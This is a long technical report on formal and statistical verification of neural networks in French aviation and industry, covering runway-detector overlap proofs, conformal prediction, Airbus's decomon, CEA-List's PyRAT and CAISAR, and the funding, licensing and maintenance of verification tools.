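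Each image in the original LARD dataset has only one labelled runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) adds hundreds of major airports with several runways and defines the approach more narrowly. All published proofs on LARD images concern a single runway.

### From corner bounds to overlap bounds

A classifier's answer either changes or stays the same, but a detector's box can be slightly wrong. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover:

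IoU = area of intersection / (predicted area + true area − area of intersection).

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap, from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) call a detector stable around an image if the IoU stays above a threshold, usually 0.5, for every disturbance in a given set. They first run an existing verifier, which gives an interval for each side of the predicted box. They then use these intervals to bound the IoU, which is hard because the formula multiplies and divides.

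Suppose the true box runs from (10, 10) to (30, 20), so its area is 200. The verifier has shown that each side of the predicted box stays within one pixel of the corresponding true side. The simple way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each step of the formula:

- predicted area: between 18 × 8 = 144 and 22 × 12 = 264
- intersection: between 18 × 8 = 144 and 20 × 10 = 200
- union: between 200 + 144 − 200 = 144 and 200 + 264 − 144 = 320
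- IoU: between 144/320 = 0.45 and 200/144 = 1.39

The lower bound is below the threshold, and the upper bound is impossible. The calculation combines the smallest intersection, which requires all four sides to move inward, with the largest predicted box, which requires them all to move outward.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this by showing that moving one side towards its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other sides are. The lowest IoU must therefore occur when every side is at one end of its interval. Four sides with two ends each give 16 boxes to check. In the example, the IoU is lowest when all four sides are moved inward, and the detector passes because that IoU is 144/200 = 0.72.

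This bound is exact for the four intervals but may be too pessimistic about the network, because the intervals don't record how the sides move together. For instance, if a change in brightness always shifts the whole box to the right, the four sides will never all move inward.

### Results on runway images

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, in clear weather and between 0.6 and 2 kilometres from the runway. Their small network had three convolutional layers and returned only the four coordinates of one box. The table shows the percentage of boxes that the verifier proved stable using CROWN, a method equivalent to DeepPoly.

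| Disturbance | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The exact bounds make a large difference and take negligible time to compute compared with running the verifier. But they can't make up for a poor first step, and no box passed when the verifier used plain interval bounds. The noise and brightness percentages are consistent with 36 images rather than 40, so a few were probably left out.

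The disturbances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one grey level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The noise in the table would then be between a tenth and a fifth of a grey level, too small for the image file to record, and the brightness changes would be one or two levels.

Distance from the runway also affects the guarantee. With a brightness change of only 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 for one image taken far away. Cohen and colleagues conclude that their "toy model" is unstable at long range. A low bound doesn't prove instability, but the same pixel error does reduce the IoU more for a small box. The true boxes in these images cover between 70 and 706 pixels. Moving every side of a 10 by 7 box inward by one pixel reduces the IoU to 0.57, while the same change to a 32 by 22 box reduces it only to 0.85.

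### Is overlap the right property?

A proof about the IoU may not guarantee that the next network gets the input it needs. In the worked example, the box with an IoU of 0.72 passes the test but cuts off all four edges of the runway, so the cropped image is missing the corners that the next network is supposed to find.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note that the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three runway corners are visible. They therefore require the predicted box to contain the whole runway, in addition to the close overlap that ordinary detector tests require. Containment should be easier to verify than intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of overlap, because it takes only four comparisons between the bounds on the predicted box's sides and the true box. However,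 standard detectors rarely satisfy it because they are trained to draw tight boxes.

Cohen and colleagues also tried to combine their proofs with another group's published results for a corner-finding network. Their detector was stable on every image for noise up to 0.0002, but the corner network was stable on every image only up to 0.00000001, so the smaller figure limits the whole system. They call the combination naive, and even the smaller figure may be too high. When noise moves the detector's box, the software crops the image differently. The corner network then receives an image that differs from the original by much more than the small amount of noise its proof covers.

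### Larger detectors

Real detectors such as SSD and YOLO are more complicated than Cohen's. They start from many preset boxes, called anchors, predict how to adjust each one, and keep the result with the highest confidence score. In *IoUCert* (2026), Brückner, Mercado and colleagues from the London company Safe Intelligence and Imperial College London extended verification to networks of this kind and tested some of them on LARD.

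They bound the IoU directly from the adjustments, which avoids the approximation involved in converting the adjustments to coordinates. They also have to check every box that could have the highest confidence. If one box's confidence lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could rank highest, so both must pass the check.

On LARD images of 128 by 128 pixels, IoUCert proved a version of YOLOv3 with 8.7 million parameters robust on all 50 test images for brightness changes of up to 0.1, and on 42 for changes of up to 0.3. It proved an SSD model with 11.3 million parameters robust on 40 of 50 images at 0.1, taking an average of 12 minutes per image, and found that the model was not robust on the other ten. A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, which is far more relevant to flying than a change of one or two levels.

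The comparison with Cohen's results is not quite fair, because IoUCert splits undecided problems. Splitting works well for brightness, contrast and motion blur, which can be described with only a few numbers. Brückner and colleagues report no results on LARD for noise. They also replaced the networks' max pooling layers with averages to make verification easier, and chose test images that the networks already got right. When they put Cohen's overlap bounds into their own tool, it performed about as well as with their tighter bounds, which take longer to compute. The improvement over the French work therefore seems to come mainly from the rest of the tool.

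The international competition has moved more slowly. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 object detection benchmark that still uses a much smaller version of YOLOv2. The property to be verified requires only that at least one box keep predicting the same object with enough confidence.

### Decomon and networks that replace simulations

Ducoffe developed decomon, Airbus's verification library, to make formal methods easier for the company's data scientists to use. It works with networks written in Keras, a popular Python library. Airbus's *Getting started* explains that the user converts the network with one command, then requests guaranteed upper and lower bounds on its outputs when each input value stays within a given range.

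*Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025) describes two ways of computing these bounds. Forward methods carry bounds from the input to the output and take about as long as running the network. Backward methods, such as CROWN, start from the output and express it in terms of earlier layers until they reach the input. They give tighter bounds but need preliminary bounds on the input of every ReLU, which a forward method can supply. Decomon offers both. Cohen and colleagues used a competing open-source library, auto_LiRPA, for the runway detector, but their method also works with decomon.

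Airbus's most detailed published use of decomon is on a surrogate, a network that replaces a slow physical simulation, rather than on a network that reads camera images. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied a network that takes 216 loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 stresses in its structure. With fast predictions, an airline could base maintenance on each aircraft's actual history instead of worst-case assumptions for the whole fleet.

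Similar loads should cause similar stresses. The team therefore required that if every load changes by at most 5%, every predicted stress changes by at most 5% too, or by at most 1 unit where the original prediction is between −10 and 10. They checked this around 1,000 test points in three steps:

1. An adversarial attack looked for counterexamples and found them at 442 points.
2. Decomon tried to prove the property at the remaining 558 points and succeeded at 554.
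3. An exact solver proved the last four.

The whole process took 17 seconds, compared with 267 for the exact solver alone. For a version of the network trained for longer, it took 320 seconds instead of 1,091. The networks had only 330 ReLUs, so it isn't surprising that decomon's approximation was nearly always precise enough.

The verification worked well, but the networks failed at about 45% of the test points, and longer training hardly changed this. The networks were research prototypes. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes attempts to improve them by using decomon's bounds during training to penalise the network whenever its guaranteed output range extends beyond the permitted one. On five of the most troublesome outputs, the share of points where attacks succeeded fell by 5 to 10%.

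A surrogate network that predicts an aircraft's braking distance can safely overestimate it, but an underestimate could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Ducoffe (2022) presents both formal and statistical ways to check that such a network always overestimates. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) instead describes how to choose weights that guarantee the network overestimates the reference model over its whole input range. The stress proofs, by contrast, cover only the regions around 1,000 points.

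### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up proof in favour of a statistical guarantee. It treats the detector as a black box, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Zouzou and colleagues, from Airbus and Toulouse research groups, applied it to two full-sized YOLO detectors with inputs of 640 by 640 pixels:

1. Run the detector on calibration images, which played no part in training, and measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short of the true box.
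2. For each side, choose a margin that is large enough for all but a small share of these images.
3. On a new image, move each side of the predicted box outward by its margin.

If the user accepts a failure rate of α, the guarantee is

P(the enlarged box contains the true box) ≥ 1 − α.

Because any of the four sides can fail, each is allowed a quarter of the permitted failure rate α. For example, with α = 0.3 and 99 calibration images, the margin for the left side is the 93rd smallest of the 99 errors.

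Zouzou and colleagues chose α = 0.3, so at least 70% of the enlarged boxes should contain the runway. The measured share was between 74% and 77%. For YOLOv5 with fixed margins, the sides moved outward by an average of 9 pixels, and the boxes became about 16% longer in each direction.

Without the margins, YOLOv5 scored 96.9% on mean average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed and false detections. The score was 0.8% when a detection counted only if its box also contained the whole runway. Adding the margins raised this stricter score to 56.9% and lowered the standard score to 92.7%.

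A failure rate of up to 30% is too high for landing an aircraft. The user can choose a smaller α, but this makes the boxes larger and requires more calibration images. With the error divided among four sides, the minimum is 4/α − 1 images. A failure rate of one in a thousand requires at least 3,999 images, more than the 2,315 in the study's entire test set, and one in a million requires about four million.

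### Proof or statistics?

Each proof covers every disturbance in the stated set, including any that an attacker might choose. But the verifier needs the runway's true position, so engineers can prove this property only for images that someone has already labelled. Their evidence about future flights is the share of test images for which a proof succeeded, which is also a statistic. A high share at Reykjavík in clear weather is weak evidence about another airport in rain.

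A conformal guarantee does apply to new images, whatever causes the detector's errors. But it allows some failures and, as Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that the new images resemble the calibration set. The failure rate is also an average over all images, so failures could be concentrated in fog or at long range. The margins don't help if the detector misses the runway altogether.

Conformal prediction is currently more useful than proof for detecting runways. It works on the detectors that engineers would want to use, and it addresses containment, which the next stage needs. Proof is better suited to hazards that engineers can describe exactly, such as a known range of brightness. Researchers have also begun to combine the two methods. Zouzou and colleagues cite work that keeps a conformal guarantee valid when someone tampers with the input, by using limits on how fast the network's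 output can change.

Neither guarantee shows the crew whether the current image is bad, so a landing system would probably also need a monitor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares redundant signals and rejects faulty ones. The paper's network predicts the positions of points on the runway and the uncertainty of those predictions, and the check uses both to reject faulty outputs in flight.

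CertifAI's work suggests that monitors should flag likely errors rather than unfamiliar images. A monitor that rejects everything unlike the training data can discard correct answers, and the monitor best at recognising unfamiliar images isn't always the best at catching mistakes. A monitor that flags likely errors has to be tested on the detector it will protect, and retested if the detector changes.

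## Trials in industry, embedded systems and defence

CEA-List has tried PyRAT and its other tools on industrial problems through several publicly funded programmes. Of these, Confiance.ai has the most published results. Companies brought their own use cases to the programme, and CEA-List changed both how the networks were trained and how it verified them.

### Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai ran from January 2021 to September 2024 as part of France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan. ActuIA puts Confiance.ai's funding at €45 million over four years. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* lists 13 founding members: nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Naval Group, and four research bodies (CEA, Inria, Saint Exupéry and SystemX). Later arrivals brought the total to about fifty partners. They aimed to produce methods and tools for building AI into critical products.

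PyRAT was meant to prove local robustness for image classifiers. In 2022 the goal was to make it faster and more accurate on high-definition images, according to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs guaranteed* (2022). The published result is for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which Lemesle and colleagues say can count as small in industry. A full high-definition frame has about 41 times as many pixels.

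To analyse even images of 224 by 224 pixels, the team had to move PyRAT's computation to a GPU and reduce its memory use. A zonotope with one noise symbol per pixel value would need about 480 gigabytes to store in full for a layer of 800,000 values.

The researchers also trained networks to be easier to verify. These networks classified 95% of images correctly, and PyRAT proved more than 90% of the test set robust to small changes. Some of the images proved robust may have been misclassified, so these figures show only that more than 85% of the images were both classified correctly and proved robust.

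Lemesle and colleagues don't name the dataset or give the number of classes or the size of the changes. Without the size, the result is hard to interpret, since doubling the noise on the runway images cut the number of proofs by more than two thirds. The proofs probably ran on a GPU, and if so, they also lack PyRAT's protection against rounding errors.

CEA-List's publicity goes further than this result. *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* gives, as one example, a proof that a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. A single brightness value can describe low light reasonably well, but rain alters patches of the image by large amounts. A proof would first need a mathematical model of rain, and Lemesle and colleagues describe none.

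### What certified training costs

The 90% figure comes from a technique called certified training. At every step, it passes a whole set of altered images through the network, much as a verifier does, and reduces the worst error that the resulting bounds allow, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on each training image.

Suppose a network scores the correct class 2 points above the next class on an image, but the bounds guarantee only that the correct class never falls more than 1 point behind when the pixels change. In ordinary training this image already counts as a success, but certified training keeps adjusting the weights until the correct class is guaranteed to stay ahead.

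Each step of certified training takes longer, because even the box domain needs about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run. The loss of accuracy is usually a bigger concern. The bounds can be loose even for a stable network, and certified training then penalises that network too, which leaves fewer ways to fit the images. Lemesle and colleagues don't report how accurate the same networks were after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much certified training reduced their accuracy.

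Certified training also takes skill to apply. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared certified training algorithms under the same conditions and tuned their settings systematically. Almost all of them then did better than their published results, so a company that copied the published settings might give up more accuracy than necessary. The method also requires retraining any existing network, which makes it of little help to an engineer who receives a finished network from a supplier.

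### Testing Renault's weld inspection

Renault wanted to use a neural network to check photographs of welds. The company had already shown that the system was feasible, but quality managers were reluctant to rely on it at stations where an operator did the checking, especially for critical welds. According to *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a competition page on the same problem, a human operator still does the inspection for legal reasons.

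CEA-List says PyRAT has been used to assess the robustness of Renault's weld inspection but gives no proof rate. This work may be the source of the 224-pixel result. More information is public about AIMOS, the testing tool that CEA-List developed under Confiance.ai.

AIMOS uses a method called metamorphic testing. If a photograph of a sound weld is slightly blurred, for example, the network's answer should still be "sound". AIMOS compares the network's answers for the two photographs, so nobody has to label the blurred one. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, the team automatically generated images of rear-axle welds with different focus and exposure, ran several models on them and ranked the models by stability.

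A company might need tests as well as proofs to check how a network handles blur, which can change a pixel at the edge of a weld by dozens of grey levels. A box large enough to contain the blurred photograph would also contain a vast number of meaningless images, and no useful network would give the same answer for all of them. A verifier can avoid this problem if it can describe the blur with a few numbers, as IoUCert did for motion blur, but it must also support every layer of the network. AIMOS only needs to run the model, so it works equally well on support vector machines and other kinds of model.

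Stability alone isn't enough to choose a model, since one that classified every weld as sound would be perfectly stable. Stability figures also depend on whether networks are assessed individually or in groups. When AIMOS tested the 45 ACAS Xu networks for symmetry, 42 were more than 95% stable, but the other three were only 60% to 70% stable. The first CAISAR paper grouped the networks by previous advisory, and no group fell below 89.7%, so its figures didn't show how weak those three were.

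Renault planned to add AIMOS to its quality control process. Other partners improved reliability without metamorphic tests or proofs. Air Liquide's network for counting gas bottles made mistakes at night and in bad weather. The company's engineers removed raindrops and snowflakes from the input images and converted night scenes to daylight, which raised precision above 98% without retraining.

### Combining attacks and proofs

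*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, a Confiance.ai paper by Khedher, Awadid and colleagues from SystemX and CEA, recommends that a company first try to prove a network's robustness. If that isn't feasible, the company should run adversarial attacks, and if those succeed, it should strengthen the network. The paper later advises starting with the attacks, because it is too early to attempt a proof for a network already known to be vulnerable. This second order is more practical, and PyRAT follows it by looking for counterexamples before computing any shapes.

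Proofs and attacks together also put lower and upper bounds on the share of robust images. If PyRAT proved 90 out of 100 images robust and attacks succeeded on four others, the true share would be between 90% and 96%. Engineers could then concentrate on the six undecided images.

Khedher and colleagues left the application of this procedure to real industrial cases for future work. They also consider the available methods for time series not advanced enough, which matters to any company that wants to monitor machines with sensors.

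### After Confiance.ai

By March 2024 the programme had assembled more than 60 software components, including 30 it had developed itself. The European Trustworthy AI Association now looks after the results. b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association* describes it as a non-profit initiative, launched in 2025, that maintains a collection of open-source guidelines and tools. CAISAR would fit this collection, but PyRAT is closed-source, so its maintenance still depends on CEA-List, which can license it free of charge for research and teaching.

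SystemX, which led Confiance.ai, has started a 48-month research project called CSIA on trust in generative and hybrid AI. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* lists nine initial partners, including ONERA, Thales, Safran and Naval Group. The CEA isn't among them, though the project is open to new members.

### DeepGreen and Aidge

A verified network still has to run on the product's own computer, which often has little memory and power. The DeepGreen project is developing Aidge, an open-source platform for deploying networks on such computers. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, a 2024 paper from ONERA and CS Group, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues say that the national research agency ANR funds DeepGreen, which has about twenty French partners and runs until 2027, but they don't give its budget.

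Aidge can import a network or train one, optimise it for a small device and generate source code for the chosen chip. Engineers can train networks with TensorFlow or PyTorch, but Perotto and colleagues object that deploying them then relies on extra modules that are proprietary or opaque. They also want France and Europe to depend less on American software and the American chips it supports best.

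Their paper examines what an aviation authority would require from such a platform. Under DO-178C, the answer depends on the assurance level. Verification by tests is enough at level D, while engineers must trace requirements to the source code at levels B and C, and to the executable program at level A. For a trained network, Perotto and colleagues derive four requirements:

- every operation, from dividing the data to compiling the code, must give the same result each time, so all random seeds must be explicit
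- each layer must keep the same identifier from the trained model to the generated code
- a record of every operation, with its order, inputs and settings, must allow someone else to repeat the whole development
- every model and operation must have an unambiguous formal definition

The first requirement is difficult to meet for training on a GPU, where rounding can differ between runs.

Perotto and colleagues propose keeping the network in a single project with its data and descriptions of its operational design domain and the hardware. Aidge could then automatically produce some of the evidence for an assurance case, for instance by checking whether the training data cover the intended operating conditions or by estimating the longest time the program could take on a given processor. These proposals are preliminary and do not come from a certification trial.

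PyRAT's role in Aidge also seems to be mostly a plan. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge funding from DeepGreen but list collaboration with Aidge as future work. They want PyRAT to handle more of the arithmetic found in embedded systems, such as mixtures of integers and floating-point numbers. The programme ONERA published for a DeepGreen workshop on aeronautics lists the demonstration of Aidge separately from Lemesle's talk on verifying an embedded ACAS Xu network. The day ended with a discussion of what Aidge would need to help significantly with certification.

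A closer connection between Aidge and PyRAT could help extend PyRAT's real-number proofs to the installed program. Aidge generates that program, so it could supply the verifier with the order and precision of each calculation. The workshop also included a talk on an ONNX standard for critical embedded systems. Such a standard could help ensure that both tools interpret a file in the same way.

### CEA's tasks in SAIF

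SAIF is a national research project on safe AI through formal methods. ANR funds the project under France 2030 as part of the €73 million programme on the foundations of AI. Chihani's CEA presentation, *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, lists eight tasks and the tools that CEA-List would bring to them.

| CEA's task | Tools |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | AIMOS |
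| An open framework that unites different verifiers | CAISAR |
| Recurrent, graph, transformer and quantised networks | PyRAT |
| Properties based on generators | Colibri |
| Monitoring and fail-safe procedures | PARTICUL |
| Training methods | PyRAT, Colibri |
| Links between verification and explanation | PyRAT, PARTICUL |
| Reasoning from similar cases | PARTICUL |

Colibri is a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. PARTICUL learns without labels to detect parts that recur across a set of images, and gives each detection a confidence score. It can help explain a network's answer or flag an unfamiliar input.

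The task on generators probably concerns properties like those in the aircraft taxiing benchmark, where a second network produces the images from a few characteristics of the scene. Engineers then don't have to define the set of all images that show a runway, but they must show that the generated images are realistic.

Chihani's presentation describes plans and reports no results. PyRAT's better results on vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025 show progress on one of the planned tasks. But Lemesle and colleagues don't include SAIF in their 2025 list of funders, so it isn't clear that the project paid for this work.

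### Defence funding and military use

Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that PyRAT received funding through AINCEPTION, a project of the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development in the EU. They don't give the project's budget or partners, or explain what PyRAT did in it. They do say that PyRAT's task in TRUMPET, a civil European project that also funded it, is to verify the robustness of privacy-protecting networks for medicine.

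The applications CEA-List has described are civil or follow civil rules. They include offshore platforms, car welds, medical networks and the collision avoidance study, in which Airbus worked to the draft civil standard ED-324. Neither Lemesle and colleagues nor CEA-List, in its list of PyRAT's uses, mentions work for the DGA, the defence procurement agency, or AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency. The DGA did contribute to the DEEL white paper on certification, but that was a study of principles and did not involve a trial of PyRAT.

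Defence companies had access to the Confiance.ai tools as partners in the programme. Thales used the programme's methods on a network that finds objects of interest in aerial images, a task with military applications. CEA-List reports that Thales checked the algorithm, added synthetic training images and assessed the network's performance, but doesn't mention a formal proof or PyRAT.

Thales has published a formal verification study with the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) uses the verifier Marabou to check the local robustness of an AI system that would detect faulty components on board a satellite. At least one French defence company therefore has staff who can verify neural networks, but the study involves neither a weapon nor a CEA tool.

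Military use of PyRAT is possible, since the CEA and ONERA both do defence research and much of that work is never published. But the AINCEPTION grant doesn't establish it, because the money could have paid for general improvements to the software. Better evidence would be a report that identified a military neural network, the property PyRAT checked and the number of proofs it completed.

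## Institute teams and university labs compared

An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, and its manufacturer may have to repeat a proof whenever it changes a network or the computer that runs it. The manufacturer therefore needs someone to maintain the verifier long after the first certification. Alberti and colleagues present long-term maintenance as an advantage of working at an institute, writing that CAISAR has "the durable support of CEA-List and a dedicated developing team". They doubt the long-term usability of SAVer, a university tool whose development seems to have stopped.

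One suggested difference is that students write much of a university's software and leave when they graduate, while an institute employs permanent engineers. The table compares CEA-List's two tools with four from universities. Thirteen verifiers took part in VNN-COMP 2026.

| Tool | Main developers | Licence | Record | Place in VNN-COMP 2026 | Work with industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | CEA-List research engineers | closed, free for research and teaching | in development since 2019 | 3rd | Airbus, Renault, Technip Energies |
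| CAISAR | CEA-List researchers | open (LGPL) | releases since 2022 | none (runs other verifiers) | partners in Confiance.ai and DeepGreen |
| α,β-CROWN | students and a professor at the University of Illinois | open, with a BSD licence for the core library | competition entries since 2021 | 1st | MathWorks |
| nnenum | students and a professor at Stony Brook University | public code | papers since 2020, latest entry in 2026 | 11th | none known |
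| Marabou | Katz and colleagues | public code | first paper in 2019, version 2.0 by 2024 | did not enter | studies with Airbus and Thales |
| SAVer | University of Padua | public code | apparently inactive by 2025 | did not enter | none known |

The table gives the claim little support. SAVer fits it, but α,β-CROWN has won every VNN-COMP since 2021.

### Frama-C and Why3

The best evidence for the institutes comes from older software. The CEA and Inria first released Frama-C, their platform for analysing C programs, in 2008. The CEA still distributes it, according to Frama-C's contributor agreement. Airbus was trying out Caveat, an earlier CEA tool, in 1999, so the CEA has worked on proof tools for C programs for more than 25 years.

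Most of Frama-C's source code is under version 2.1 of the LGPL, according to its licence notice. Anyone can use and modify the software, but people who distribute a modified version must share its source code on the same terms. Outside programmers can contribute after signing an agreement on the rights they grant the CEA.

Why3, the basis of CAISAR, has lasted almost as long, but it was created by Inria and university researchers near Paris, not CEA-List. They released it in 2010 as the successor to a tool called Why. Frama-C uses it, as do the SPARK tools that AdaCore sells for verifying Ada programs. Alberti and colleagues also cite its use on robot navigation algorithms and quantum programs. Its developers are still releasing new versions, and CAISAR's changelog records a move from Why3 1.6.0 in June 2023 to 1.8.2 in December 2025.

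Why3's history suggests that software lasts when people with permanent posts maintain it, whether at an institute or a university. François Bobot, one of its original developers, later joined CEA-List and co-wrote both main papers on CAISAR. CORA, the verifier from the Technical University of Munich, is another example. Matthias Althoff introduced it in 2015, four years before work on PyRAT began, and was on the team that entered CORA in the 2026 competition.

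Frama-C is also an imperfect guide to the future of PyRAT and CAISAR. The C language changes slowly, so an analyser for C programs can stay useful for years with modest maintenance. Neural networks change faster, and CAISAR's graph format covers part of version 13 of the ONNX operator set, which is already several versions old. A verifier that nobody updates will soon be unable to read new networks, even if its proofs are still correct.

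### Who writes the code

α,β-CROWN has already survived the loss of nearly all its first developers. VNN-COMP (2021) lists nine people from four universities on the winning team. Only Huan Zhang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, was also on the 2026 team. Zhang is now a professor at the University of Illinois and leads Verified Intelligence, the group that publishes the tool, with developers at several other American universities.

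New students overlap with the old ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists eight team members in 2025, led by the student Xiangru Zhong with Zhang as adviser. Seven of the eight were still involved with the verifier a year later, according to the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, although four of them did no work on the competition problems.

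The group also keeps its students' work in one codebase. According to the code page for *β-CROWN*, a method the group published in 2021, the implementation is now part of the main α,β-CROWN code. The page itself contains only the commands for reproducing the paper's results. A new student can therefore start from a single working program instead of a separate prototype for each paper.

The handover at Stony Brook was less smooth. In 2025 one student, Ali Arjomandbigdeli, entered nnenum with Stanley Bak as supervisor. In 2026 Bak entered it with Doug Wehbe and Eli Pregerson instead. Each year's entry came from a student's own copy of the code. The new team reduced the memory that convolutional layers need and added some support for residual connections, which let values skip layers. nnenum had been the most successful verifier in CAISAR's ACAS Xu experiments, but it came 11th, and the organisers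 counted 58 of its results as wrong or missing a counterexample.

Bak and Wehbe also entered a new verifier, Vibecheck, which they built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second, ahead of PyRAT, and had no wrong answers. If two people can build a leading verifier that quickly, an old code base is worth less than it used to be, and a lab can replace a tool that has fallen behind. An aircraft manufacturer would still need someone who understands the new code and will answer questions about it in ten years.

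Other university tools seem to have declined. Lemesle and colleagues describe MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, as a state-of-the-art verifier, but nobody entered it in the competition in 2025 or 2026. Teams may skip a competition for many reasons, though. Marabou was also absent both years, but researchers from Thales and KTH used it in a 2025 study.

Even SAVer is weaker evidence than it looks. It verifies support vector machines, which attract less research than neural networks, so its developers may have stopped because the subject had become less popular. SAVer is also public, so people can still run it after its developers leave. Alberti and colleagues did so in 2025, and it was much faster than PyRAT on their test.

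PyRAT's developers change too. Lemesle and colleagues name five main contributors and list two of them, Serge Durand and Samuel Akinwande, as past contributors. The 2025 team was Augustin Lemesle, Tristan Le Gall and Julien Lehmann. By the 2026 competition, Lehmann had moved to the software company OCamlPro but was still working on the entry, while Lemesle and Le Gall remained at CEA-List. Durand had returned to CEA-List, and Sasha Cuau had joined the team.

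CAISAR's team has been more stable. Four of the five people who wrote the first paper, *CAISAR*, also co-wrote the main paper three years later. Aymeric Varasse, who co-wrote the later paper, now works at Software Heritage, an archive of source code.

CEA-List also depends on students. PyRAT's method for choosing which input to split came from Durand's doctoral research. The CEA advertised an internship for a master's student to design, code and benchmark CAISAR's support for properties based on a network's confidence. Alberti and colleagues consider these properties particularly important for CAISAR's future, but they don't appear in the changelog up to version 5.0. Another internship offer, *Reduce RAM usage for neural network verification tool*, concerns PyRAT, whose memory use had limited its work on large images.

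Institute teams and university labs both use temporary staff for important work, and both need a permanent member to pass on knowledge. At Illinois and Stony Brook that person is a professor, who also has to teach and publish. CEA-List has several research engineers who can spend more of their time on the software. This should make its tools less vulnerable to one person's departure, but PyRAT's team is so small that losing Lemesle would probably set it back badly.

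### Who pays

A permanent contract keeps an engineer employed, but doesn't ensure that the engineer will keep working on the same program. Lemesle and colleagues list only fixed-term sources of funding for PyRAT:

- France 2030, through the SystemX institute and the DeepGreen project
- two civil European projects, SPARTA on cybersecurity and TRUMPET on privacy in medicine
- AINCEPTION, from the European Defence Fund

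Alberti and colleagues acknowledge partial support for CAISAR from DeepGreen and SAIF. Neither team reports how much CEA-List contributes from its own budget. Confiance.ai has ended, and DeepGreen runs until 2027. If no later project needs a neural network verifier, CEA-List will have to pay for maintenance itself or move its engineers to other work.

American university teams depend on similar funding. The 2021 paper *Beta-CROWN* lists grants from the National Science Foundation and from US Army and Air Force research laboratories. It also lists awards from Google, Capital One and J.P. Morgan, and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence supported Zhang. The 2026 competition report, which Bak co-wrote, acknowledges money from the Air Force, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA.

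Institute teams and university labs differ mainly in what happens between grants. A professor without a grant may be unable to take on new students, whereas CEA-List can keep its permanent engineers and assign them to the next project. Their skills stay at the institute even if work on PyRAT slows. Alberti and colleagues' promise of durable support is encouraging, but it comes from the team itself, with no budget or end date.

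### PyRAT's closed licence

As of November 2026, PyRAT is still closed-source. Ladner and colleagues' report lists a closed CEA licence, with a free academic licence for research. Lemesle and colleagues mention that the academic licence also covers teaching. Companies therefore need a separate agreement with the CEA.

Keeping PyRAT's code closed is a specific choice by CEA-List rather than a general policy, since Frama-C and CAISAR are both open. Lemesle and colleagues don't explain the choice, but its advantages for CEA-List are fairly clear. The institute can charge companies for access or offer PyRAT as its contribution to a joint project. It can add a feature for one partner without showing it to that partner's competitors, and competing research groups can't copy its methods directly from the code.

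An institute's partners get a supplier that knows the software and has a reason to adapt it to their networks. This could help with certification. At the least strict level of tool qualification, a manufacturer wouldn't need the source code, and Airbus has qualified aiT and Stackanalyzer, two commercial tools from the German company AbsInt. For a stricter level, CEA-List could, under contract, document how it built the tool, while a university lab may have kept few of the necessary records.

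PyRAT's proofs are only as reliable as its code, and researchers without access to that code can't check, for example, whether it rounds every bound in the safe direction. They can test PyRAT on problems with known answers, but those tests might miss a rare error.

Outsiders also couldn't continue PyRAT if CEA-List stopped developing it. Another group could copy and fix the public code of α,β-CROWN or SAVer, but PyRAT's users would depend on the CEA to release the code or find a new maintainer. PyRAT has better institutional backing than SAVer, but losing it would have worse consequences. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by asking the CEA to deposit the source code with a third party, which would release it if support stopped.

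Open code has also spread α,β-CROWN's methods beyond Zhang's group. The tool's core library, Verified Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA*, has a BSD 3-Clause licence, which permits almost any use, including in commercial products. Cohen and colleagues, including researchers from Airbus and ONERA, used the library for their runway detector.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used auto_LiRPA to build SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that shows what a non-specialist could achieve. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds and stops without a result if the bounds aren't tight enough. It solved 46% of the 3,373 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN and 79% for PyRAT. Kaulen could not have built SuperSimple on PyRAT in the same way without access to PyRAT's source code.

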